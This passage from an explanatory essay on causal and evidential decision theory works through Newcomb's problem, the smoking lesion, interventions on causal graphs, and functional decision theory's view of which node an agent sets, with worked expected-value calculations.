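# Counterfactual reasoning in causal decision theory: removing the causes of an act, and acts that contradict a prediction

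## Newcomb's problem and two ways to suppose an act

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a theory of rational choice, you should choose the act with the best expected result, holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news, measured by ordinary conditional probability. The two rules agree about most everyday choices, since an act is usually good news because of what it causes. They differ when an act is a sign of something good that it doesn't cause. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969.

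### The problem and its payoffs

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets the problem in a game show. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted which she would do. A mechanism put the million in the opaque box if the oracle predicted one-boxing and left it empty if the oracle predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and she knows that nothing she does now can influence the prediction. Whichever act she considers, she is 99% confident that the prediction is correct. She cares only about the money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

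| | Oracle predicted one-boxing (million present) | Oracle predicted two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The oracle is wrong in two of the four cells. In one, the agent takes both boxes when the million is present and gets $1,001,000. In the other, the agent takes only the opaque box when it is empty and gets nothing. These are prediction-contradicting cases, in which the agent does something other than what the oracle predicted.

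People have disagreed about what to do here from the start. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) included Nozick's review of letters about the problem from readers of *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 writers, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 taking both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% of them chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the online encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

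### Expected value and the case for one box

The argument for taking one box uses a calculation with conditional probabilities. An agent's credence is her degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Her conditional probability for S given A is Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), when Cr(A) is above zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent thinks it a toss-up whether she will one-box. Her credence of 0.5 in one-boxing divides into 0.495 for one-boxing with the million present and 0.005 for one-boxing with an empty box. So her credence in the million given one-boxing is 0.495 / 0.5, or 0.99. By the same reasoning her credence in the million given two-boxing is 0.005 / 0.5, or 0.01. (If she started out leaning towards one act, the joint figures would change, but the conditional ones would stay at 0.99 and 0.01.)

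An act's expected value is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability on the supposition that the agent does the act. Kment writes the formula in a way that most decision theories can share:

U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) × V(O)

Here V(O) is the value of an outcome O, and Cr_A is the agent's credence function under the supposition that she does A. EDT and CDT differ over what Cr_A is, which is to say over what it means to suppose an act. Under EDT it is plain conditional probability: the agent asks how likely each outcome is given that she does A, as she would if she had just learned that she was going to do it. For the two options this gives

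- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing scores far higher than two-boxing, and it would still score higher with a much less accurate oracle. If the oracle's accuracy is a, one-boxing scores 1,000,000a and two-boxing scores 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a, so one-boxing scores higher whenever a is above 0.5005. Many of Nozick's correspondents worked out that figure and, he complained, saw no further problem.

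### The case for both boxes

The argument for two-boxing needs no probabilities. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way. An act dominates another when it has a better outcome in every state of the world, and the dominance argument is that an agent should never choose a dominated act.

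That principle needs some restriction, because otherwise it permits bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying affects whether she passes.

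One possible restriction is that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, so that doing one act rather than another is no evidence about which state obtains. This would block both the student's argument and the argument for two-boxing. Nozick considered this restriction in his original essay and rejected it. In the restatement that Gardner printed, he imagines a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also gives them a scholarly temperament. The son would enjoy an academic career somewhat more than a career in baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father is, but it cannot change who his father is. Nozick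 concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state. The student's studying influences whether she passes, but the agent's choice of boxes has no influence on what the oracle predicted yesterday.

In a second argument for two-boxing, given in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which act would be better for her. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice before she gets it, and it is hard to see why she should need the signal, or even the friend, to follow it. A one-boxer has to hold that she should act against the advice she knows anyone who could see into the box would give.

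Nozick pointed out that a two-boxer fully expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. He was correcting many of the letter writers, who had read the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the oracle.

### Holding fixed what the act does not influence

The smoking lesion is a better-known problem similar to the son's choice of career. In it, smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but smoking is harmless. A genetic lesion makes some people want to smoke and, separately, causes cancer. An agent who knows all this and enjoys smoking is deciding whether to smoke.

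*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for a version with a gene. Smoking without cancer is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. Her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Under EDT, smoking scores 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining scores 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain. But abstaining cannot remove the gene. It only deprives her of a pleasure and spares her some bad news. Most people who hear the story think she may as well smoke, and the natural explanation is that she should hold the gene fixed when she compares the two acts. Whether or not she has it, smoking leaves her better off by 1.

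The structure is easy to draw as a causal graph, a diagram with variables as nodes and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, draws one arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, with none between smoking and cancer. The gene is an upstream node, meaning a direct or indirect cause of the act. Newcomb's problem has a similar shape if the oracle works by examining the agent beforehand. Her earlier state of mind leads to both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines the contents of the box. CDT treats both cases the same way, by cutting the act off from its usual causes and leaving everything upstream unchanged.

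A defender of EDT can dispute how far the lesion case supports CDT by arguing that the lesion acts through a craving, which the agent can feel. Once she has noticed the craving, lighting a cigarette tells her nothing more about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. (Vassend traces this reply, the "tickle defense", to the philosopher Eells.) The reply does not resolve Newcomb's problem as stated, because there the agent is 99% confident in the oracle given either act, whatever she has noticed about herself. So someone could consistently smoke and one-box. Nozick warned that an easy case does not decide a hard one merely by resembling it, and that whoever offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case seems harder.

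The idea of holding fixed what the agent can't influence became a formal theory during the 1970s. In *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), dated May 21, 1972, Robert Stalnaker described deliberation as comparing what will happen if I do one thing with what would happen if I did another. He therefore proposed that the expected-value formula use the probability of a counterfactual instead of the probability of an outcome given the act. A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were so, whether or not it is. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and distinguished the resulting theory from EDT. Lewis published his own version in 1981, where he complained that EDT commends "managing the news" about matters the agent can't control.

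There are two ways to suppose an act, and Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* matches them to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are persuaded by the indicative conditionals that if they take one box they will be millionaires, and if they take both they will not. Two-boxers are persuaded by the counterfactual that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than they will be after taking both. The second way is a form of subjunctive supposition, a general term for any rule that turns a credence function into one that gives how likely things would be if an act were done.

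English counterfactuals can be read in more than one way. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines an agent who has two-boxed against a perfect predictor and received $1,000. Many people can hear it as true that, had she one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen this and she would have a million dollars. They can also hear it as true that, had she one-boxed, the prediction would still have been two-boxing and she would have nothing. The first is a backtracking counterfactual, in which a different present act implies a different past. CDT needs the second reading, because the first brings back the correlation that CDT is supposed to set aside.

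### The weight on a failed prediction

Once the agent holds the prediction fixed, she uses the same credence in getting the million for both acts. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things she cares about depend causally on her available acts. There are two here. Whichever act she chooses, she gets the million under the first hypothesis and doesn't get it under the second. If her credence in the first is m, one-boxing scores m × 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores m × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so two-boxing wins by 1,000 whatever m is.

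For the agent who began undecided, m is 0.5 and two-boxing scores 501,000. Of that, 500,500 comes from the outcome in which she two-boxes and finds the million, though she would give that outcome a probability of only 0.01 on learning that she two-boxes. If she becomes nearly sure that she will two-box, m falls to about 0.02 and that outcome gets little weight. But in scoring one-boxing, she must then give a weight of about 0.98 to the other outcome that contradicts the prediction, in which she one-boxes and finds the opaque box empty. Under CDT the two weights are m and 1 − m, so they always add up to 1. Under EDT they are 0.01 each. If the predictor is infallible, meaning that the agent is certain it is right whichever act she does, both weights are zero under EDT but still add up to 1 under CDT.

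A causal decision theorist can answer that none of this is a forecast. Stalnaker thought it rational for an agent to take both boxes and then bet that the million is absent. If she had one-boxed, she should have bet that it was present, but choosing differently would have changed only the betting odds, not the contents of the box. Critics find this position hard to make sense of as practical reasoning. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defence of one-boxing, presents as decisive the objection that an agent who already expects to two-box can justify it only by the aim of getting more than she would if she one-boxed, and that this aim is unintelligible.

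The answer and the complaint both depend on using the same value of m for both acts. This gives two-boxing its $1,000 advantage, but it also means counting, for at least one of the acts, an outcome in which the predictor was wrong. The agent is almost certain that such an outcome won't happen, or completely certain if the predictor is infallible, so CDT needs a reason why it should count towards her choice at all.

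## How to evaluate an act by removing the arrows into it

A causal graph makes it easy to see where the weights m and 1 − m come from. To evaluate an act, you remove the arrows that run into it, set the act to one of its possible values, and calculate the expected payoff. Setting a variable this way, with every other mechanism unchanged, is an intervention, and do(a) stands for the intervention that sets the act to a. In this version of CDT, you should choose the act whose intervention has the highest expected payoff.

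### Newcomb's problem on a graph

Start by drawing the graph. Newcomb's problem needs five nodes, with these arrows between them:

- disposition → prediction → box → payoff
- disposition → act → payoff

The disposition is whatever the oracle noticed about the agent yesterday that also inclines her towards one act or the other. *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal graphs, calls it her character. It is a cause of the act, and it is the only reason the act and the prediction are correlated.

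Next, write the joint probability, which is the probability of any complete combination of values, as a product with one factor for each node. Each factor gives the probability of a node's value given its parents, the nodes with arrows running directly into it:

Pr(disposition, prediction, act, box, payoff) = Pr(disposition) × Pr(prediction | disposition) × Pr(act | disposition) × Pr(box | prediction) × Pr(payoff | act, box)

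This step assumes the causal Markov condition, under which a node is probabilistically independent of everything except its own effects once you know the values of its parents. In this graph, someone who already knew the agent's disposition would therefore learn nothing more about the prediction from seeing her act.

Suppose half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, the oracle reads these dispositions without error, and 99% of agents act on the disposition they have. The oracle then predicts 99% of acts correctly, as in the original story.

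To evaluate one-boxing, delete the act's own factor, Pr(act | disposition), and write "one-box" wherever the act appears in the factors that remain:

Pr(disposition, prediction, box, payoff | do(one-box)) = Pr(disposition) × Pr(prediction | disposition) × Pr(box | prediction) × Pr(payoff | one-box, box)

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines the do-operator as the original product with one factor removed. Removing that factor corresponds to removing the arrow from disposition to act.

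The rest is arithmetic. With probability 0.5 the agent has a one-boxing disposition, so the oracle predicted one-boxing, the million is in the box, and taking one box pays $1,000,000. With probability 0.5 she has a two-boxing disposition, so the box is empty and taking one box pays nothing. Running through the same steps for do(two-box) gives the other score:

- do(one-box): 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
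- do(two-box): 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The intervention is easier to understand when compared with ordinary conditioning. In this example, the disposition determines the prediction and the contents of the box, so only four combinations have nonzero probability.

| Disposition and box | Act | Payoff | Joint probability | Given one-boxing | After do(one-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
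| One-boxing, million | One-box | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-boxing, million | Two-box | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing, empty | One-box | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-boxing, empty | Two-box | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the act contradicts the prediction. This case has a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.01, because half of agents have a two-boxing disposition and only 1% of those take one box. Removing the arrows into the act deletes its factor, 0.01, which raises the probability of the case to 0.5, a hundred times what it was. The oracle still reads dispositions as accurately as before, but dispositions no longer affect the act, so under do(one-box) the prediction matches the act only half the time.

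The share of agents with a one-boxing disposition serves as m, so the one-half is specific to this population. If only a tenth of agents had that disposition, the scores would be 100,000 and 101,000.

The smoking lesion works the same way. Suppose that half of people have the gene, that everyone with it and nobody else gets cancer, and that 80% of carriers smoke but only 20% of non-carriers do. The probability of cancer is then 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, which is why EDT scored smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2. Deleting the factor for smoking given the gene makes the chance of cancer 0.5 whichever act you set, so do(smoke) scores 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and do(abstain) scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5. Everitt and colleagues get the same four scores from a version in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and the agent decides whether to pet a kitten. They prefer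 this version because everyone now knows that smoking does cause cancer.

### What happens to the upstream nodes

Removing the arrows into an act cuts only the links from its causes to the act. Every upstream node keeps its own factor and therefore its prior probability, so the agent does not suppose that the causes of her act, such as a disposition or a gene, are absent. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, if s is the hidden state of the world and a is the act, CDT uses Pr(s) where EDT uses Pr(s | a).

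The difference is easier to see when the prior isn't one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes an agent called Cheryl who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Cheryl can't feel the deficiency and has no cravings that would reveal it. Eating a banana adds 1 to her utility, and a migraine subtracts 20.

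If Cheryl conditions on eating a banana, her credence that she has the deficiency rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and her credence in a migraine rises to about 0.65. EDT therefore scores eating the banana at about −12 and not eating it at about −2.4. If she intervenes, her credence in the deficiency stays at 0.2. The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for both acts, and the scores are −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without. Someone who thought the intervention abolished the deficiency would put the probability of a migraine at 0.1 and get scores of −1 with the banana and −2 without.

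The mistake does no harm in this example, because the banana scores 1 higher on either calculation. It would matter if the act's benefit depended on the upstream state. Suppose that Cheryl dislikes bananas, so that eating one lowers her score by 1, but that a banana cuts the chance of a migraine from 0.9 to 0.5 on days when she has the deficiency. Then do(banana) gives a migraine with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 and scores −4.6, against −5.2 for going without, so she should eat it. If she wrongly assumed that she had no deficiency, she would count only her dislike of the banana and not eat it.

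The same goes for Newcomb's problem. An agent who evaluates do(one-box) does not suppose that she has a one-boxing disposition, or that the oracle saw one in her. She supposes that she takes one box with whatever disposition she happens to have. (Setting the disposition itself would be a different intervention, with a different answer.)

### Why do(a) is not an event

Vassend calls the notation Pr(x | do(a)) misleading because it looks like an ordinary probability conditional on do(a), but do(a) is not an event in the original probability space. Vassend credits this point to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock.

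No event in the table above can be conditioned on to get the last column. An event is a set of possibilities, which here are the table's four rows. For example, "the agent one-boxes" is the set containing the first and third rows. Conditioning on an event removes the rows outside it and scales up the others in proportion, so the ratio between any two remaining rows stays the same. The two one-boxing rows start at 0.495 and 0.005, so conditioning on any event that contains both keeps their ratio at 99 to 1, whereas do(one-box) changes it to 1 to 1.

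An intervention is better understood as an operation that takes a probability distribution and a graph and returns a new distribution, which is why Hitchcock suggests writing do(a) as a subscript on Pr. The graph is needed because the probabilities alone do not determine the new distribution. Suppose the agent's act caused yesterday's prediction, and the two still matched 99% of the time. The joint probabilities of act, prediction and payoff could be the same as before, but no arrow would run into the act from anything connected with the prediction. Then do(one-box) would have an expected payoff of 990,000, and causal decision theorists would take one box.

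You can still compute an intervention from conditional probabilities, as long as you use several of them. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, does this by conditioning on the act together with each possible state of its direct causes, and then averaging with the prior probabilities of those states:

Pr(x | do(a)) = Σ Pr(x | a, c) × Pr(c), where c ranges over the states of the act's direct causes

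In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with a one-boxing disposition pays $1,000,000 and one-boxing with a two-boxing disposition pays nothing. Averaging these with the prior weights of 0.5 gives 500,000 again. (Each conditional probability has to exist, and one of them doesn't if nobody with a two-boxing disposition ever takes one box. The payoff then has to come from knowledge of how the boxes work.)

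Huber concludes that intervening is a form of conditioning. The agent conditions on her total evidence, which includes both the fact that the act happens and the fact that she made it happen, and this makes at least one version of CDT a kind of EDT. That seems mathematically right, but I doubt it would reconcile defenders of the two theories, since the weights still depend on the causal judgement.

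Plain conditioning on one-boxing would weight the two dispositions at 0.99 and 0.01. The only reason to use 0.5 and 0.5 is that the act does not influence the disposition, and defenders of EDT usually want to avoid relying on this.

### From causal graphs to a theory of choice

Statisticians and philosophers developed this method for scientific inference before anyone applied it to Newcomb's problem. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, contains a "manipulation theorem" for calculating the probabilities after an intervention from those before it. The theorem also covers interventions that leave some of the arrows into a variable in place. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a closely related approach in the same years and introduced the do-notation.

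A year later, Glymour and Meek applied the idea to decision theory in *Conditioning and Intervening*. They argued that causal and evidential decision theorists had misdescribed their dispute, which depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes their claim that the disagreement "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Both sides can maximise expected value in the ordinary way, but causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidential decision theorists deny this.

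For this to work, interventions have to be events after all, so Glymour and Meek enlarge the probability space by adding a node with a single arrow into the act. The node's values are "set the act to one-boxing", "set it to two-boxing" and "leave it alone". By the Markov condition, the node is independent of the disposition, since neither causes the other and they have no common cause. So learning that the agent has intervened to one-box is not evidence about her disposition, although learning that she one-boxes is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Cheryl is sure that she is intervening, she should also believe that the deficiency isn't what makes her eat the banana today. Her ordinary conditional probabilities then equal her interventional ones, so EDT and CDT recommend the same act.

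The proposal faces a problem when an agent knows the graph's structure but not its probabilities. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, sharpens an example of Stern's. An agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, the probability that she intervenes to smoke and the probability that she gets cancer are both 0.9, and on the other they are both 0.1. On each hypothesis, the intervention and the cancer are independent. Her overall credence in cancer is 0.5. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises her credence in it to 0.9, so her credence in cancer given the intervention is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She would abstain because of a correlation that she knows she can't exploit, which is the reasoning that CDT was meant to rule out.

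Stern avoids this by returning to a formula of Lewis's. The agent scores each intervention separately under every causal hypothesis she takes seriously, where a hypothesis consists of a graph and the objective chances on it. She then averages the scores, weighting each by her prior credence in the hypothesis. In the example, the chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts. So we must revise the idea that the two camps share a single formula and differ only about what happens when someone decides.

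### Whether a choice is an intervention

Interventions are appealing largely because they resemble experiments. Suppose that people who take a certain supplement get a certain disease less often, but only because they also tend to exercise. In a controlled trial, the experimenter decides who takes the supplement, so taking it is no longer a sign of exercise. An agent making a decision can think of herself as the experimenter, assigning herself to an act. Pearl regards this as common sense. Stern quotes his remark that interventions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey", and notes that Pearl avoids the name "causal decision theory" because it might suggest that some non-causal theory could guide decisions.

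Stern also favors causal graphs for a more practical reason, because they can be small, whereas Lewis's dependency hypotheses are too detailed for anyone to hold in mind. The agent may leave out any variable, provided that she includes every common cause of two or more of the variables she keeps. She can also reason directly from what causes what, without first deciding how to interpret a counterfactual conditional.

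Real choices, however, have causes. An agent's character and history shape how her deliberation ends. Schwarz points out that an intervention in the technical sense needs a cause of the act that is independent of the causes already on the graph, and that there may not be one. Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines what she does, and the oracle sometimes errs only because it sees dispositions imperfectly. Nothing could then break the link between disposition and act. The agent still has a choice to make, just as a robot does, though few people think robots have a will that escapes causation.

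Even where an independent cause exists, it may be the wrong kind. In another of Schwarz's examples, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they qualify as interventions, but they are not something she does, and it would be odd for her to choose by asking what to expect if one occurred. Stern, who is more sympathetic to the approach, agrees that an agent can choose without intervening. If the predictor is right in every possible case, the act cannot have an independent cause, and Stern thinks the agent should not regard herself as intervening, although she still has a decision to make. In other cases she should be unsure whether she is intervening.

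These objections are strong against the claim that an intervention actually takes place whenever someone decides. They are much weaker against the calculation, which doesn't require any event that breaks the link between disposition and act. Suppose the oracle reads dispositions correctly 99% of the time, and the agent is Schwarz's, whose disposition determines her act. The act's factor is now always 0 or 1, but you can delete it as before. The million is in the box with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the scores are again 500,000 and 501,000.

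Schwarz goes further and argues that causal decision theorists can drop interventions. They can treat "the million is there" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses, weight each by the agent's credence in it, and condition on the ordinary act within each. An act's payoff under each hypothesis then doesn't depend on what caused the agent to do it. This is more or less the theory that Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed around 1980, with causal graphs filling in the details of the hypotheses.

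But if removing the arrow is only a device for calculating, causal decision theorists still have to explain why an agent should evaluate her acts using a graph that omits a link she believes exists. Everitt and colleagues give the evidential side's reply, which is that if an act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, doing it is evidence about the hidden state, whatever causes what. A causal decision theorist can accept this but deny that such evidence is a reason to act. The graph shows where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

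### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend defends the graphical version of CDT with an argument that doesn't involve predictors. Suppose your computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone. The natural reasoning is that leaving it alone won't change how it behaves, while tinkering will probably make it worse. Vassend argues that CDT can represent this reasoning and EDT can't.

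The formal example has three variables, which can be illustrated as the weather, the position of a valve that responds to it, and how well a machine runs. The machine runs well only if the valve is open on hot days and shut on cold ones. Suppose hot and cold days are equally common, and the valve is in the right position 90% of the time. (Vassend gives no exact figures, only that the weather is roughly even and the match usually good.) If you force the valve open, you cut the arrow from weather to valve, and the machine runs well only on hot days, with probability 0.5. If you force it shut, the probability is also 0.5, because the machine runs well only on cold days. If you do nothing, you cut no arrows and the probability stays at 0.9. CDT therefore agrees with the natural reasoning that doing nothing leaves the probability of a good result unchanged and that interfering lowers it.

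EDT uses only one probability distribution, so your unconditional credence in a good result must be a weighted average of your credences given each thing you might do. If your credence is 0.9 given that you do nothing and 0.5 given that you interfere, and you think there is a 10% chance that you will interfere, then your unconditional credence is 0.86. Doing nothing is therefore good news, since it raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.9. More generally, a weighted average is below its highest value whenever a lower value has some weight. An evidential decision theorist must therefore give up either the claim that doing nothing makes no difference or the claim that every way of interfering makes things worse.

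The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the agent gives some probability to interfering. If she were certain that she would leave the machine alone, she could hold both claims without contradiction, as long as she still had conditional credences for the acts she had ruled out. This exception is narrow, because people who are deliberating are not usually certain what they will do.

A more important limitation is that EDT still gives the right advice. With these figures it ranks doing nothing first, at 0.9 against 0.5. Vassend accepts that a defender of EDT can say that doing nothing raises the probability of a good result, but objects to what this does to the agent's other beliefs. If your computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems reasonable to put the probability of a trouble-free week at two thirds. Under EDT you can't simply do that, because your credence must also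 account for how likely you are to start tinkering. The objection has some force, but an evidential decision theorist can fairly reply that the record comes from weeks in which you left the computer alone, so two thirds was a probability conditional on not tinkering from the start.

Another reply is to add the act to the graph as a node, with "do nothing" as one of its values, and to choose conditional probabilities that match the results of intervening. EDT then gives all the same results as CDT for the machine. Vassend answers that this makes EDT too easy to defend. By the same method, one could stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking equals its probability given do(smoke), and the smoking lesion would no longer be a problem for EDT. If evidential decision theorists may use causal knowledge to choose their conditional probabilities in this way, the two sides have little left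 to disagree about.

Vassend thinks that people overlooked cases like the machine because they equated every decision with an intervention. In the usual examples each option cuts the same arrows, so the option of cutting none never comes up. Newcomb's problem can include that option if the agent may also let her disposition determine her choice, without knowing which disposition she has. Using the joint probabilities in the table, that option is worth 0.495 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 1,001,000 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.495 × 1,000 = 500,500. This is halfway between the scores for do(one-box) and do(two-box), so two-boxing still has the highest score.

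## Which node to set: the act, the disposition or the decision procedure

So far the agent has always set her act. But the do-operator works equally well on any other node, and setting one further upstream can change the recommendation in Newcomb's problem from two-boxing to one-boxing.

### One graph, three interventions

To compare the options, add a node at the top of the graph for the output of the agent's decision procedure, the method that takes her from her beliefs and desires to a choice. Like addition, it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The arrows are now

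- output → disposition → prediction → box → payoff
- disposition → act → payoff

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know what her decision procedure will output and gives each possible output a credence of 0.5. Her disposition always matches the output, her act always matches her disposition, and the oracle reads 99% of dispositions correctly.

If she sets the act, she removes the arrow from disposition to act, and the scores are 500,000 and 501,000, as before.

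If she sets the disposition, she removes the arrow from output to disposition but keeps the two arrows leading out of the disposition, so both the act and the prediction change with it. She then finds the million with probability 0.99 if she has a one-boxing disposition and 0.01 if she has a two-boxing one, so the scores are 990,000 and 11,000, as under EDT. Setting the output gives the same scores because the disposition follows the output.

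| Node she sets | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Chance that the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 500,000 | 501,000 | 0.5 |
| Disposition | 990,000 | 11,000 | 0.01 |
| Output of the procedure | 990,000 | 11,000 | 0.01 |

She gives a large weight to a failed prediction only when she intervenes between the disposition and the act. If she intervenes earlier in the causal chain, the oracle stays as accurate as it is in the story.

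Setting the disposition and setting the output give different answers if the oracle never examined the agent. Suppose it knows only her decision procedure, and ran that procedure on the problem itself to make its prediction. An arrow then runs to the prediction from the procedure's output, but not from her disposition. Setting the disposition leaves the prediction at even odds, so the scores go back to 500,000 and 501,000, while setting the output still gives 990,000 and 11,000.

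Salamon (2009), in the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, sorts agents by the node they set. An "actions" agent sets her act and takes both boxes, and as far as Salamon can tell she is a causal decision theorist. An "innards" agent sets the physical circuitry between her senses and her behaviour, which corresponds to the disposition here. She takes one box if the oracle scanned that circuitry. An "algorithm-output" agent sets the output of the computation she carries out, and she takes one box even if the oracle only reasoned about that computation.

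All three agents ignore the causes of the node they set. As a reply in the comments explains, each must therefore treat that node as independent of everything except the node's effects. For example, an innards agent treats her circuitry as unrelated to that of a similar agent elsewhere. The three agents ignore different correlations because they set different nodes.

### Why causal theorists set the act

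On the standard causal view, an agent should set the act because only the act is still up to her. Her disposition took shape before yesterday, and the oracle has already read it. A causal decision theorist can accept the figures of 990,000 and 11,000 as the answer to the separate question of which disposition it would have been good to have. If the agent could choose her disposition before the oracle looked, that choice would itself be an act, and under CDT she should choose to become a one-boxer. Yudkowsky (2010), who rejects CDT, agrees in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the same advice follows from every theory.

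Having a good disposition is separate from acting on it. Suppose, as in the earlier population, that the oracle reads dispositions perfectly but 1% of people act against theirs. Setting a one-boxing disposition then gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010. The $10 above $1,000,000 comes entirely from people who have the one-boxing disposition but take both boxes.

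The main objection to setting the act is that it ignores information. In the problem as stated, acts and predictions match, but the agent compares her options as if her act and the prediction were unrelated. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that when an agent supposes that she performs an act, EDT preserves too many correlations and CDT preserves too few.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched the predictor predict a thousand games correctly. When the next player takes only one box, Bob confidently expects it to contain the million. On his own turn, he evaluates his options with a different graph, in which his act has no connection with the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case.

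Bob can answer that he isn't treating himself as an exception. He expects the prediction to match his own act too, and he would bet on it, as Stalnaker's two-boxer does. He removes the arrow only to compare acts, and he would do the same for the previous player if he were advising her instead of predicting what she would win. This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves regard such suppositions as tools that the agent builds from her beliefs, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as beliefs.

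But it doesn't settle whether Bob has removed the correct arrow. The smoking lesion problem suggests that an agent should ignore some correlations between her act and its causes. A critic of CDT needs a reason to keep the correlation between the act and a prediction but ignore the one between the act and a lesion.

### Putting the intention in the graph

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to supply one within CDT. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 but now argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

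The argument depends on separating the act from the decision. The act is what the agent does with the boxes. The decision is the whole state of mind, including her beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention to do it. A decision causes an act, but it can also have other effects. People's faces, for instance, often show what they intend.

Spohn introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner shows at midnight tonight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward doesn't depend on whether you then drink it. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

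Spohn's solution is to draw one arrow from the decision to the scanner's reading and another from the decision to the drinking. If you really decide to drink before midnight, the decision gets you the money and makes you sick, and the money is worth more to you than avoiding the sickness. Really deciding includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

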